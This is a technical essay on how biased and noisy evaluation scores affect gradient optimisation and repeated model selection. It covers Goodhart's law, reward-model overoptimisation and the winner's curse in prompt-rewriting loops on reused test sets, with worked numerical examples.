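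Preference training, which adjusts a language model towards answers that people or a reward model rank higher, has already made use of this trade-off. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. A gradient based on one sampled chain of reasoning is noisy, since another sample could look very different. A gradient computed with the reasoning left empty is much less noisy but biased. They mixed the two and showed that the error floor for the mixture is

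squared bias + γL × variance

This is a floor on the average squared slope. Minimising mean squared error also minimises this floor when γL equals 1, the only case the optimality theorem covers. At smaller step sizes, noise counts for less in the formula, so the best mixture shifts towards the less biased signal. If signals A and B have independent noise, the best weight on B is 5 percent when γL is 1, 29 percent when it is 0.1 and 80 percent when it is 0.01. A developer who picks the most accurate signal for a single reading will therefore usually rely too much on the precise, biased one.

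In their experiments, the mixture beat the best alternative method by up to 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.8 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that report win rates. This supports accepting some bias to reduce noise, but only bias relative to the training objective. The models learned from answers ranked by a reward model called ArmoRM, and in the theory, the true gradient includes any systematic error in those rankings.

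Other optimisation research also supports using some biased gradients. Driggs, Liang and Schönlieb (2020), in *On Biased Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, compared methods that reuse stored gradients to reduce noise. On non-convex problems with n training examples, the proven bound on computation grows with √n for a biased method called SARAH and with n^(2/3) for two unbiased methods. With a million examples, those factors are 1,000 and 10,000. The bias comes from out-of-date gradients, so it shrinks as the model stops changing. Chen and Luss (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators*, proved that biased estimates can perform like unbiased ones if their error vanishes as the sample grows. For example, a sample variance that divides by N rather than N − 1 is too low on average by a fraction 1/N. Neither result covers an AI judge that favours long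 answers, because that bias doesn't shrink when the model stops changing or when the judge scores more questions.

### Bias in proportion to the slope

If z is zero, the bias vanishes wherever the true slope does, so it adds nothing to the floor. As long as m is below 1, the method still reaches the optimum, but more slowly. With a fixed step size, noise may still leave some error.

The error-prone AI judge that shrinks every gap between models to 60 percent of its real size is close to this case. Its bias is −0.4 times the true slope, so m is 0.16. A gradient method following its scores would take longer to reach the same point. A developer who only ranks candidates would lose no speed if the scores had no noise.

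Most of the practical evidence for this case comes from gradient compression, in which computers that train a model together send each other only the largest entries of the gradient. Ajalloeian and Stich trained an image classifier this way, keeping 1 percent of the entries. That allows m to be as high as 0.99, and the theory permits a hundredfold slowdown. In practice the classifier reached the same training error as one trained on full gradients, somewhat later. (Both runs used momentum, which the theorem doesn't cover.)

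As m approaches 1, the guarantee disappears because the floor has 1 − m in its denominator. On the bowl, suppose the signal cancels nine-tenths of the true slope and also has the additive bias of 0.2. The remaining slope is 0.1x, so the method settles at −2 instead of −0.2, and the loss there is 2 instead of 0.02, a hundred times as large. If the signal cancelled the whole slope, the additive bias would keep the method drifting and it would never settle.

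The size of the bias is a crude guide to the harm it does, however. A signal that doubles every true slope has a bias as long as the gradient itself, so m is 1 and the theorem promises nothing, yet its only effect is to double the step size. Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, therefore replaced the limit on the bias with a condition on direction:

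∇fᵀE[g] ≥ β‖∇f‖² − c

where g is the signal that the method follows. The signal may be wrong by any amount as long as it points sufficiently downhill, except for a shortfall c. They combine this with a limit on the signal's average squared length and prove that the bias contributes c/β to the floor on the squared slope. For bias that meets Ajalloeian and Stich's assumption, c/β works out at z²/(1 − m), the same floor as before. If the signal's squared length also grows with the loss itself, their bound contains a factor that increases exponentially with the number of steps, which a small enough step size keeps in check.

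They also mapped how eight earlier sets of assumptions about biased gradients relate to one another. In six of the eight, c is zero, which rules out additive bias. Theorems based on those six show that SGD can reach the optimum with biased gradients. But additive bias is the realistic assumption for an evaluation that still favors some trait after the real differences between candidates have gone, so the theorems don't apply to it.

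### When nothing pulls back

Some traits don't affect true quality at all over a wide range. Users may be equally happy with answers of 200 and 300 words, for example. In such a flat direction the true slope is zero, so the method only follows bias and noise. After T steps the bias has moved the model by γbT, and the noise has spread it by about γs√T. The two are equal when

T = (s/b)²

which doesn't depend on the step size. For a bias of 0.2 and noise of 1, it comes to 25 rounds. For signal A, with noise of only 0.1, it comes to a quarter of a round, so bias dominates from the start. The square root assumes fresh noise in every round, and errors that carry over from one round to the next spread the model faster.

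The next table compares the flat direction with the bowl when the bias is 0.2, the noise is 1, the step size is 0.1 and the method starts at the best point.

| Rounds | Flat: drift from bias | Flat: spread from noise | Bowl: drift from bias | Bowl: spread from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 400 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

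In the bowl, the errors from bias and noise both stop growing within a few dozen rounds, and the error from bias stays smaller. Both errors keep growing in the flat direction, and by round 400 the bias has moved the model four times as far as the noise typically has.

While the loss is flat in this direction, this movement doesn't increase it. The movement is also consistent with the PL condition, because the theorem bounds the loss and not the position. But suppose that after 400 rounds the developer puts the model into a voice assistant, where long answers are tiresome, and the loss in this direction becomes x²/2. The drift now adds 32 points to the loss, and the spread adds about 2. Further rounds would bring the model back to within about 0.2 of the best point if the signal it follows also reflects the new conditions. If the signal stays the same, the drift continues and increases the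 loss by a larger amount each round.

A slope that exists but never gets steep enough is a more serious problem. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example based on the Huber loss, which is curved in the middle and straight on both sides:

h(x) = ½x² + ½ for |x| ≤ 1, and |x| for |x| > 1

The slope of the loss is never more than 1 in size, and the biased gradient subtracts 2 from it. To the right of x = 1, the true slope is 1 and the biased gradient is −1, so every step moves x further right by the step size γ and raises the loss by γ. Smaller steps delay this increase, but no step size prevents it.

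The guarantee about slopes still holds here, since the average squared slope is 1 and the bound is 4, but it doesn't rule out a loss that grows without limit. The PL condition fails because it would require the slope to keep growing as the loss grows.

The switch from a floor to unlimited growth is abrupt. If the gradient subtracted 0.5 instead of 2, the method would settle at x = 0.5 with an excess loss of 0.125. With 0.99, it would settle at x = 0.99 with an excess loss of 0.49. With 1.01, it would never settle, but it would move outwards so slowly at first that a developer could easily think it had levelled off.

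The mildly biased score in the earlier example of accuracy and length has the same structure if each extra unit of length does the same harm, however long the answers already are. The bias is then one point per unit, twice the true slope, and nothing in the score stops answers from getting longer. If each extra unit does more harm as answers get longer, as it probably does once they become tedious, a pull appears and the drift may stop. Whether error accumulates therefore depends at least as much on how true quality falls in the biased direction as on the evaluation.

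The pull may also exist only near the current model. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) requires its version of the PL condition only where the loss is below a threshold, and still separates the effects of the starting point, the bias and the noise. But it assumes that the bias vanishes on average. A permanent bias could push the method out of the region where the pull is strong enough, as it does in the Huber example.

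### Momentum makes errors last

Some gradient methods accumulate error where plain gradient descent doesn't. Accelerated methods, which Nesterov introduced in 1983, carry some of the earlier movement into each new step. With exact gradients, they need far fewer steps than plain gradient descent.

Devolder, Glineur and Nesterov studied in 2014 what happens when the gradients are inexact. They considered a source of information, which they called an oracle, that returns an approximate value f̃(y) and slope g̃(y) at any point y, such that for every x in the allowed region

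0 ≤ f(x) − [f̃(y) + g̃(y)ᵀ(x − y)] ≤ (L/2)‖x − y‖² + δ

The approximate straight line never rises above the function, and it falls below it by at most δ more than curvature would explain. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of Nesterov's work, set out the resulting theorem. If f is convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with flat or straight parts) and R measures the distance to the solution, the excess loss after N steps is at most

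- LR²/(2N) + δ for plain gradient descent
- of order LR²/N² + Nδ for the accelerated method

If LR² is 1, δ is 0.001, and we ignore constant factors in the accelerated bound, then after 10 steps the accelerated bound is 0.020 and the plain bound is 0.051. After 100 steps, the accelerated bound is 0.100 and the plain bound is 0.006. The accelerated bound is lower early on, but its accumulated error later outweighs the gain from acceleration.

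Plain gradient descent diverged on the Huber loss, but it does not diverge here because the theorem restricts it to a bounded region. If the region has diameter D, a constant bias of size b satisfies the definition with δ at most 2bD. On an unbounded line, no finite δ would be enough.

Whether error builds up depends on how much weight the method gives to past errors. For plain gradient descent, the bound averages the errors of all N steps, so each has a weight of 1/N and the weights sum to 1. *Proximal bundle algorithms for nonsmooth convex optimization via fast gradient smooth methods* (2020) derives the weights for an accelerated method. The latest error has a weight of 1, and the error at step i has a weight of roughly (i/N)², so an error made halfway through still counts for about a quarter of its size at the end. These weights sum to about N/3, so the total error grows with the number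 of steps even if no single error does. An accelerated method can therefore tolerate large errors early but needs increasingly accurate gradients later.

Developers can also use intermediate methods, which have bounds of the form LR²/N^(1+p) + N^p·δ, where N is the number of steps, δ is the oracle's error, and p runs from 0 for plain gradient descent to 1 for full acceleration. *Universal Intermediate Gradient Method for Convex Problems with Inexact Oracle* (2017) provides such a method for functions of varying smoothness. At p = ½, the error term in the bound is 10δ after 100 steps, compared with 100δ for full acceleration.

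Gasnikov and colleagues caution that the theorem concerns particular pairs of scheme and error model, and they don't claim that every accelerated method accumulates every kind of error. For example, the result changes when the loss pulls the method back towards the minimum, as strongly convex losses do by curving upwards by at least μ everywhere. *Wall-Clock Complexity for Zeroth-Order Optimization with Tunable Oracle Fidelity* treats errors that are a fixed but unknown function of the point the method examines, which is close to what a biased, low-noise evaluation produces. Its bounds for strongly convex losses level off with or without acceleration. The accelerated bound levels off at a value √(L/μ) times as high, where L is the maximum curvature, so it is ten times as high when L is 100 times μ.

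A team that starts each round from the last winner and tries changes in all directions is taking something like plain gradient steps. If it instead goes further in the direction that won last time, for example by lengthening answers again because longer ones won, it adds momentum. A bias in one round's score then affects which candidates the team tries in later rounds, as well as which of them it chooses.

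## What happens to true quality over many rounds of selection?

Selecting checkpoints by a biased score can leave a fixed loss or make a model steadily worse, just as biased gradient steps can. A small example produces both outcomes. A model has a skill a and a trait v, which could be agreeableness, and both start at zero. Its true quality is

Q = a − 0.05v²

A little agreeableness costs almost nothing (0.05 points at v = 1), but a lot is expensive (5 points at v = 10). In each round the developer makes four candidates, which differ from the incumbent in skill and in agreeableness by independent standard normal amounts. The best-scoring candidate replaces the incumbent. The developer could use any of three scores:

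- The runaway score, a + v, has no noise. It rewards agreeableness and misses its cost.
- The noisy score is a plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1. It neither rewards nor penalises agreeableness.
- The self-limiting score, a + v − 0.05v², has no noise. It gives the same bonus for agreeableness but also registers the cost.

### The calculation

Under the runaway score, a candidate's change in score is the sum of its changes in skill and agreeableness. Each is standard normal, so the sum has a standard deviation of √2. The best of four candidates averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, which raises the score by 1.46 points a round. Skill and agreeableness contribute equally, so each rises by 0.73 points. Under the noisy score, skill and noise contribute equally, so skill again rises by 0.73 points a round, and the other 0.73 points of the winner's lead are luck.

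The expected cost depends on the average of v², which is the square of the average v plus its variance. Under the runaway score, the average v after t rounds is 0.728t and the variance grows by 0.746 a round. Expected true quality is therefore

E[Q] = 0.728t − 0.05(0.530t² + 0.746t) = 0.691t − 0.0265t²

This peaks at t = 0.691/(2 × 0.0265), or about round 13, at 4.5 points. It is back at zero near round 26. Under the noisy score, agreeableness only wanders, with a variance of t, so

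E[Q] = 0.728t − 0.05t = 0.678t

The self-limiting score has no such simple formula, because the reward for one more unit of agreeableness, 1 − 0.1v, changes from round to round. This reward starts at 1, as it does under the runaway score, falls to zero at v = 10 and is negative beyond that. The last two columns of the table come from applying the selection-step formula round by round, with small corrections for the curvature of the score and the spread of v.

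| Round | Runaway: average v | Runaway: true quality | Noisy: true quality | Self-limiting: average v | Self-limiting: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| 13 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 14.6 | 3.2 | 13.6 | 8.3 | 14.5 |
| 26 | 18.9 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 9.0 | 19.9 |
| 40 | 29.1 | −14.8 | 27.1 | 9.7 | 33.2 |

By round 26, the runaway score has risen by 38 points at a constant average rate, while true quality has risen and then fallen back to where it started. A developer who looked only at the score would not see that true quality began to fall at round 13.

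The self-limiting score overtakes the noisy one at about the same time. Once agreeableness is near 10, more of it hardly affects the score, so selection works almost entirely on skill and gains about one point a round instead of 0.73. The self-limiting score eventually settles about seven points behind an exact score. Five of those points are quality lost directly to agreeableness, and the other two are skill that the developer gave up in the early rounds by selecting for agreeableness.

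### What pulls the trait back

The theory of biased gradients predicts the five-point loss. Under the self-limiting score, the bias is v, so its slope is always 1. The slope of true quality is −0.1v, which grows steeper as v rises and balances the bias at v = 10. With a constant bias of z = 1, a restoring pull of μ = 0.1 and no proportional bias, the formula for the error floor gives z²/(2μ) = 1/0.2 = 5. The actual loss is about 0.3 higher because v varies around 10 from round to round.

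Under the runaway score, the bias is v + 0.05v². The 0.05v² term exactly cancels the quality lost as agreeableness increases, so nothing in the score pulls agreeableness back. Both scores give the same bonus for agreeableness and differ only in whether they also penalize too much of it.

The size of the bonus still affects how high true quality rises before it declines. If the bonus were halved, making the score a + 0.5v, true quality would peak at 18 points near round 41, four times as high as with the full bonus. Selecting from 16 candidates a round instead of four has much less effect. Under the runaway score, true quality then peaks at 4.7 points near round 8, which is only slightly higher and comes sooner.

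### Why bias stays and noise does not

In a single round, the runaway and noisy scores do the same damage to the choice. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, work out how closely a score tracks the truth when the error is independent of it. If reviewers verify nothing, the correlation is

1/√(1 + r)

where r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the truth. With r = 1 that is 0.71, and 0.71 times 1.03 is the 0.73 points of skill that both scores deliver. It makes no difference to this formula what the error consists of, and You and colleagues put random noise and deliberate gaming into the same term. They also point out that noise does not average out when a venue decides on each paper only once. For one decision that is right. After the first round of the example, expected true quality is 0.66 under the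 runaway score and 0.68 under the noisy one.

The two scores diverge when the developer builds new candidates from each round's winner. The new candidates inherit the winner's agreeableness, which is a property of the model, but not its luck, which came from one run of the evaluation. After 20 rounds, luck accounts for 0.73 points of the latest winner's noisy score, the same as after the first round, while agreeableness accounts for 14.6 points of the biased score.

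Rerunning the evaluation shows the same difference. The first winner under the noisy score gets 1.46 on average but only 0.73 on a second run with fresh noise, which shows that half the gain was false. The first winner under the runaway score also gets 1.46 on average, but every rerun gives the identical number. A team could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that the model had improved, when it only shows that the evaluation has little noise. An evaluation that didn't reward agreeableness would put the gain at 0.73.

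In real loops, luck can account for more than half of the measured advantage. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and also scored every version on 600 held-out questions. To measure the luck, they split those questions, chose each round's best version on one part and checked it on the other. When they chose using 16 questions, the winner's real lead over the average candidate was between 1 and 51 percent of its measured lead. The breeder's equation predicted these ratios well, with an average error of 0.03 to 0.06 depending on how Hu and Tang modelled the spread of true effects.

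Their model also includes a case in which noise does cumulative harm. Suppose all candidates are half a point worse than the incumbent, and the developer accepts the best one whenever it scores higher than the incumbent. With independent noise of one point on each comparison, the developer accepts a harmful change in 77 percent of rounds and loses 0.39 points a round on average, even though every accepted change appears to be a gain. The losses accumulate because each accepted change carries over to the next round, while the noise that favored it does not. This may be close to the usual situation, since only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites after the first round improved on the incumbent in Hu and Tang's experiments.

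More data reduces this kind of loss. Sixteen times as many questions, newly drawn each round, would cut the noise to a quarter of a point. The developer would then accept a harmful change in only 9 percent of rounds and lose 0.04 points a round.

### Can selection fail without inheritance?

Inheritance drives the decline in the example, but a score can also fail when no candidate descends from another. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had the language model GLM-4.7 write programs that find motifs, short recurring patterns in DNA where regulatory proteins bind. Smith used a benchmark of 15 synthetic cases for selection and a separate benchmark of 53 cases, with decoys taken from the human genome, to test how well the results carried over. In some runs the model revised its program in a loop over at least 15 scored attempts, and in others it wrote a single program from scratch.

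Smith scored 197 of these one-shot programs on both benchmarks, 114 written from one prompt and 83 from another. Picking the highest scorer among them is selection without iteration. For most of the range, programs with higher selection scores also did better on the held-out cases, but this pattern stopped holding at a selection score of about 0.87, near the top. The program with the best held-out score, 0.876, had a selection score of only 0.802, so a developer choosing by the selection set would not have picked it.

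This evidence is limited because held-out performance declined at the top in only one of the two pools, and a single pathological program caused the decline. It shows that selection alone can pick a bad candidate with an excellent score, but not how often that happens.

The loops raised the selection score much further, but without much benefit. With a minimal prompt, the best run reached a selection score of 0.999, compared with 0.869 for the best one-shot program, but the best program from those loops scored 0.874 on the held-out cases, slightly below the best one-shot program. In one run with a different prompt, the selection score reached 1.019, the highest in the study, while the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. This run fit the runaway pattern of a rise followed by a fall, but its drop was the steepest of any run. Midway through the minimal-prompt loops,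 the held-out score was still rising, from 0.859 to 0.874.

### Goodhart's law

These failures are instances of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose original remark was about monetary policy. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally this is too strong, since the noisy and self-limiting scores remain useful targets for as long as anyone cares to select on them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, therefore distinguished a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this to four outcomes, defined by what happens as a developer accepts only candidates above an ever higher score:

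- No Goodhart effect: the score keeps its correlation with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

What happens to true quality depends largely on the tails of the evaluation's error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of an error falls at least exponentially as its size grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so an error many times the usual size remains a realistic possibility.

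If quality and bias are both normal, with variances A and B and covariance C, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that candidates scoring above a high threshold m have an average quality of about

m(A + C)/(A + B + 2C)

With equal variances and no covariance, this is m/2, so half of the score reflects true quality however high the threshold. But the correlation between score and true quality falls from 0.71 across all candidates to about 0.2 among those more than four standard deviations above the average score. A developer comparing a few top candidates could learn little from their scores about which was better, although all of them would be much better than average.

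They conclude that the light-tailed case stays benign even when quality and bias are dependent, but this assumes that quality varies more than bias. Otherwise A + C can be negative. For example, if agreeableness has twice the standard deviation of skill and their correlation is −0.75, the formula gives −m/4, so each extra point of score comes with a quarter of a point less skill, even though no candidate is extreme.

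### When one extreme error decides

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if bias and quality are independent, and the bias has a heavy tail while quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected quality of candidates scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. An extreme score then nearly always comes from one extreme error rather than from a fairly large error combined with fairly high quality, so it carries no information about quality. This is also why, in the earlier example of leaked test answers, testing 100 candidates produced a worse model than testing 20. If bias and quality are independent but the bias has a tail lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises expected quality without limit.

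"Catastrophic" here means that the developer ends up no better off than without selection, which is the weak form in the other classification.

When rewards are heavy-tailed, even a small change to a model can be unsafe. Developers who train a model on a reward often penalise its KL divergence from the original model. Suppose the chance that a reward exceeds t is 1/t³, so the original model gets a reward above 1,000 once in a billion answers. If the trained model does so once in a thousand answers, its average reward is about 1.5 points higher, but the divergence is only about 0.013 nats, compared with up to 0.64 for choosing the best of four answers. If the trained model instead gets a reward above a million once in a million answers, the average still rises by about 1.5 points and the divergence falls to 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, a model can have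 an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence, and that it may be no better than the original.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model were close to normal. On random strings, the results for one of the reward models were ambiguous. A deliberate search for strings with very high rewards found nothing extreme. Using the best of them in one answer out of a hundred would have used 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the errors were light-tailed too. They don't rule out rarer strings that the search missed, and they don't cover benchmarks, where leaked answers can add many points to a score at once.

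### Declines with light tails

Light tails have not prevented declines in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, picked the best of n answers by a smaller model's score, and checked the picks with the large one. The large model's score rose and then fell, following

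R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. They chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000. Expected quality under the runaway score, 0.691t − 0.0265t², has the same form with rounds in place of d.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

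In this 2024 paper, GPT-4 judged the answers, and a quadratic in d fitted the win rates about as well as the paper's preferred logarithmic formula. Both experiments used another model to measure true quality, so neither would reveal an error that this model shared with the score.

Independent noise can't explain such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is normally distributed quality plus independent normal noise, expected quality always rises with the score. The share of each extra point of score that reflects real quality corresponds to heritability in the breeder's equation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the decline is that the errors depended on quality, in that the answers the smaller reward models overrated most may have had features that the large one penalized.

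Removing the average bias at every level of quality would not be enough to prevent this. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is correct on average whatever a candidate's true quality, but has normal errors only for candidates within one standard deviation of the average and none for the rest. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling candidates with lucky errors, so selection can't raise expected quality beyond one standard deviation. (They put the limit at zero, but with normal errors it works out at one.)

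The strong form needs a closer link between error and quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed case in which quality averages 1, can't go below zero, and tends to be lowest where the bias is largest. The probability density of a bias of size x falls off as 1/xᵇ. With a minimum bias of 1, expected quality among candidates scoring above a high threshold m is about 1/m^(b−1). At a threshold of 100, that is 0.001 if b is 2.5 and 0.0001 if b is 3. Expected quality is lower with the lighter tail because a large bias then requires an even worse candidate. They built the example to have this property, so it proves that a heavy-tailed bias can drive quality to its minimum but doesn't show how common that is.

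### Many rounds against one hard selection

All these theorems concern ever stricter selection from one fixed pool, but repeated rounds can reach scores that selection from a single pool can't. In the runaway example, skill and agreeableness are independent and light-tailed, and the runaway score is about 19 when true quality peaks in round 13. To get that score in a single round, a candidate would have to be more than 13 standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one in 10⁴⁰ candidates would be, so no developer could select hard enough in one round to reach the decline.

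Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a general limit of this kind. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, selection that shifts the distribution by K nats, using M pairwise comparisons, can raise average quality by at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations and a million support 5.4. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, fitted the predicted growth closely.

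The part of the limit that involves K applies to any normally distributed score. Moving a score by 13.4 standard deviations within one pool would take about 90 nats. Thirteen rounds of choosing the best of four use at most 8.3 nats in total, because each round starts from the last winner and adds new variation around it. Those rounds reach the peak in true quality, and the start of its decline, with 52 candidates in all.

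## What changes when every round reuses the same test set?

The noisy score in the agreeableness example did little lasting harm because each round drew fresh noise. Fresh noise requires new questions every round, but developers usually reuse the same ones. Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent scores 82 percent on a 500-question selection set because it happens to answer ten more questions correctly than its accuracy would predict. When the set is reused, the model will gain the same two points again, and so will many of the models derived from it, since they answer most questions the same way.

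Writing D for the fixed set of questions, the score is

S_D(c) = Q(c) + B(c) + ε_D(c)

where ε_D(c) is candidate c's sampling error on D. This error was random when the developer drew the questions, but after that it is a fixed number for each candidate. Like a differential bias, it favours some candidates over others, and rerunning the evaluation doesn't remove it. (Reruns do average out the small changes in a model's answers from one run to the next.) Unlike a judge's liking for long answers, it shrinks as the set grows, and fresh questions expose it. Whether it builds up over many rounds depends on whether a model can go on collecting luck.

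### How much luck one round lets in

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best-scoring candidate to have been lucky, and Hu and Tang give a formula for its size. Let σ_Q be the standard deviation of true quality among a round's candidates, and σ_ε the standard deviation of the sampling error that is specific to each one. A further error, a, affects all of them equally, because the developer compares them with the same incumbent on the same questions. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those questions, every candidate looks like an improvement. On average, the winner's measured gain over the incumbent exceeds its true gain by

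k(K) · σ_ε² / √(σ_Q² + σ_ε²) + E[a]

where k(K) is the factor from the selection-step formula, 1.03 for four candidates. On fresh questions E[a] is zero, and what remains is the part of the winner's lead that the breeder's equation treats as not heritable.

Suppose that any two candidates disagree on 15 percent of questions, with one right and the other wrong. Then σ_ε² is 0.075 divided by the number of questions, so σ_ε is 6.8 points with 16 questions and 1.7 points with 256. If true quality varies by 7 points, roughly what Hu and Tang found on one of their tasks, the winner's gain is overstated by 4.9 points with 16 questions and 0.4 points with 256. If true quality varies by only 0.6 points and the candidates disagree just as often, the overstatement is 7.0 points with 16 questions and 1.7 points with 256. The overstatement is largest when the candidates are about equally good, because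 their scores then differ almost entirely by chance.

Accepting only apparent improvements makes the overstatement larger. If a candidate is truly one point worse than the incumbent and the noise is one point, the measured change is correct on average across all such comparisons. But the developer accepts the candidate only when it scores higher, which happens 16 percent of the time. In those cases it appears to gain about half a point on average when it is actually one point worse, so the accepted gains are overstated by about 1.5 points.

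### Steady decline and lock-in

If the developer draws fresh questions each round, mistakes of this kind can add up without limit. In the earlier example, where each candidate was half a point worse than the incumbent, choosing among four candidates lost 0.39 points a round. Choosing among 16 loses 0.50, because at least one of them looks better than the incumbent in nearly every round.

Reusing the questions can slow this decline. The incumbent won partly because it was lucky on these questions, and it keeps that advantage in every later comparison. A candidate without similar luck has to be better by a wider margin to win, so E[a] in the formula becomes negative. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It protects the incumbent from harmful changes, but it may also block small, real improvements.

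Suppose the half-point example uses a fixed test set, and each candidate's luck is an independent draw with a standard deviation of one point. The developer accepts a candidate only if it scores higher, so the score never falls, and the model can't lose more quality than it has gained in luck. Over 20 rounds of four candidates, the luckiest of the 80 gains about 2.4 points from luck on average, so the average loss is at most about 2.4 points, compared with 7.7 on fresh questions. After 200 rounds, the limit is about 3.2 points, compared with 77.

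This limit disappears if each candidate inherits all of the incumbent's luck and adds an independent amount of its own. The incumbent's luck then gives it no advantage over its challengers, and true quality again falls by 0.39 points a round. The score on the fixed set rises by 0.61 points a round, and it can keep rising until the model has hardly any questions left to get right by luck. Sampling error on a reused set can therefore level off early or accumulate like the runaway bias, depending on how much of it passes from one version to the next.

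### Twenty rounds on the same questions

Hu and Tang measured this in their loops of Qwen models rewriting their own instructions. In each round of the main study, a model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters saw four of its own mistakes and wrote four new versions of its instructions. The best new version replaced the current one if it scored higher on the selection questions. The tasks were sorting questions by the kind of answer they ask for (TREC), sorting customers' messages to a bank (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run used the same 16, 64 or 256 selection questions in every round, and another 600 questions measured held-out accuracy.

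They pre-registered this study, fixing its design and hypotheses in writing before it started, and ran each condition with eight random seeds. The mistakes they showed the model came from a pool of questions separate from the selection set. In their earlier runs, the mistakes had come from the selection set itself, so a larger set also gave the model more varied examples to learn from.

The starting instructions were single sentences such as "Classify the question." In companion runs that scored every candidate on held-out questions, 75 to 100 percent of the first-round rewrites on TREC improved on the starting instructions. After the first round, few rewrites helped, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task.

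The next table shows how much of the incumbent's score in the main study was luck. Each figure is the incumbent's selection score minus its held-out accuracy, in points, after subtracting the same gap for the starting instruction.

| Selection questions | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Luck accumulated over the rounds, but with 16 or 64 questions most of it came in the early rounds. Without the subtraction, final selection scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

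The model behind the formula also fits individual decisions less well, on average, after the first selection. For changes accepted in the first round, before the questions had been used to choose anything, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions, and the observed figure was 9.1, although predictions for single tasks were sometimes wrong by several points. For changes accepted later, against an incumbent chosen on the same questions, it predicted 9.7 points and the observed figure was 5.2. Lock-in would produce this kind of shortfall, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

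It is less clear whether lock-in made the loops reject real improvements. About 14 percent of late candidates had held-out gains, and the loops accepted almost none of them, but the gains were at most 1.8 points, which is within the error of a 600-question measurement. In one setting, Hu and Tang also drew new questions every round. Those loops accepted about twice as many changes as the loops that reused questions (33 against 16 over three runs) but gained less (14.4 points against 21.3). This fits the idea that reuse can protect a loop whose proposals are mostly harmful. However, there were only three runs, and the loops with new questions also had fewer usable candidates in each round.

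A larger selection set did not always produce a better model. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 questions raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K it made no reliable difference, and no condition gained more than 3.1 points. On Banking77, pilot runs with 16 questions had ended 5.4 points below the starting instruction, so Hu and Tang expected a loss in the main study too. It did not replicate. The loops ended 0.6 points below the start, which is within the margin of error, while their selection scores rose by 12.5 points. Reusing a tiny set reliably produced false progress, but it did not reliably make the model worse. (Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not help over whole runs.)

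The same pattern appeared with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, when it started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 questions, the loops' average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. GEPA, a program that evolves instructions, was also tested from a strong starting instruction. With 16 validation questions, its reported gains were 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. The small set did not clearly lead to worse instructions here, possibly because each evaluation used so few questions that GEPA could try about ten times as many instructions.

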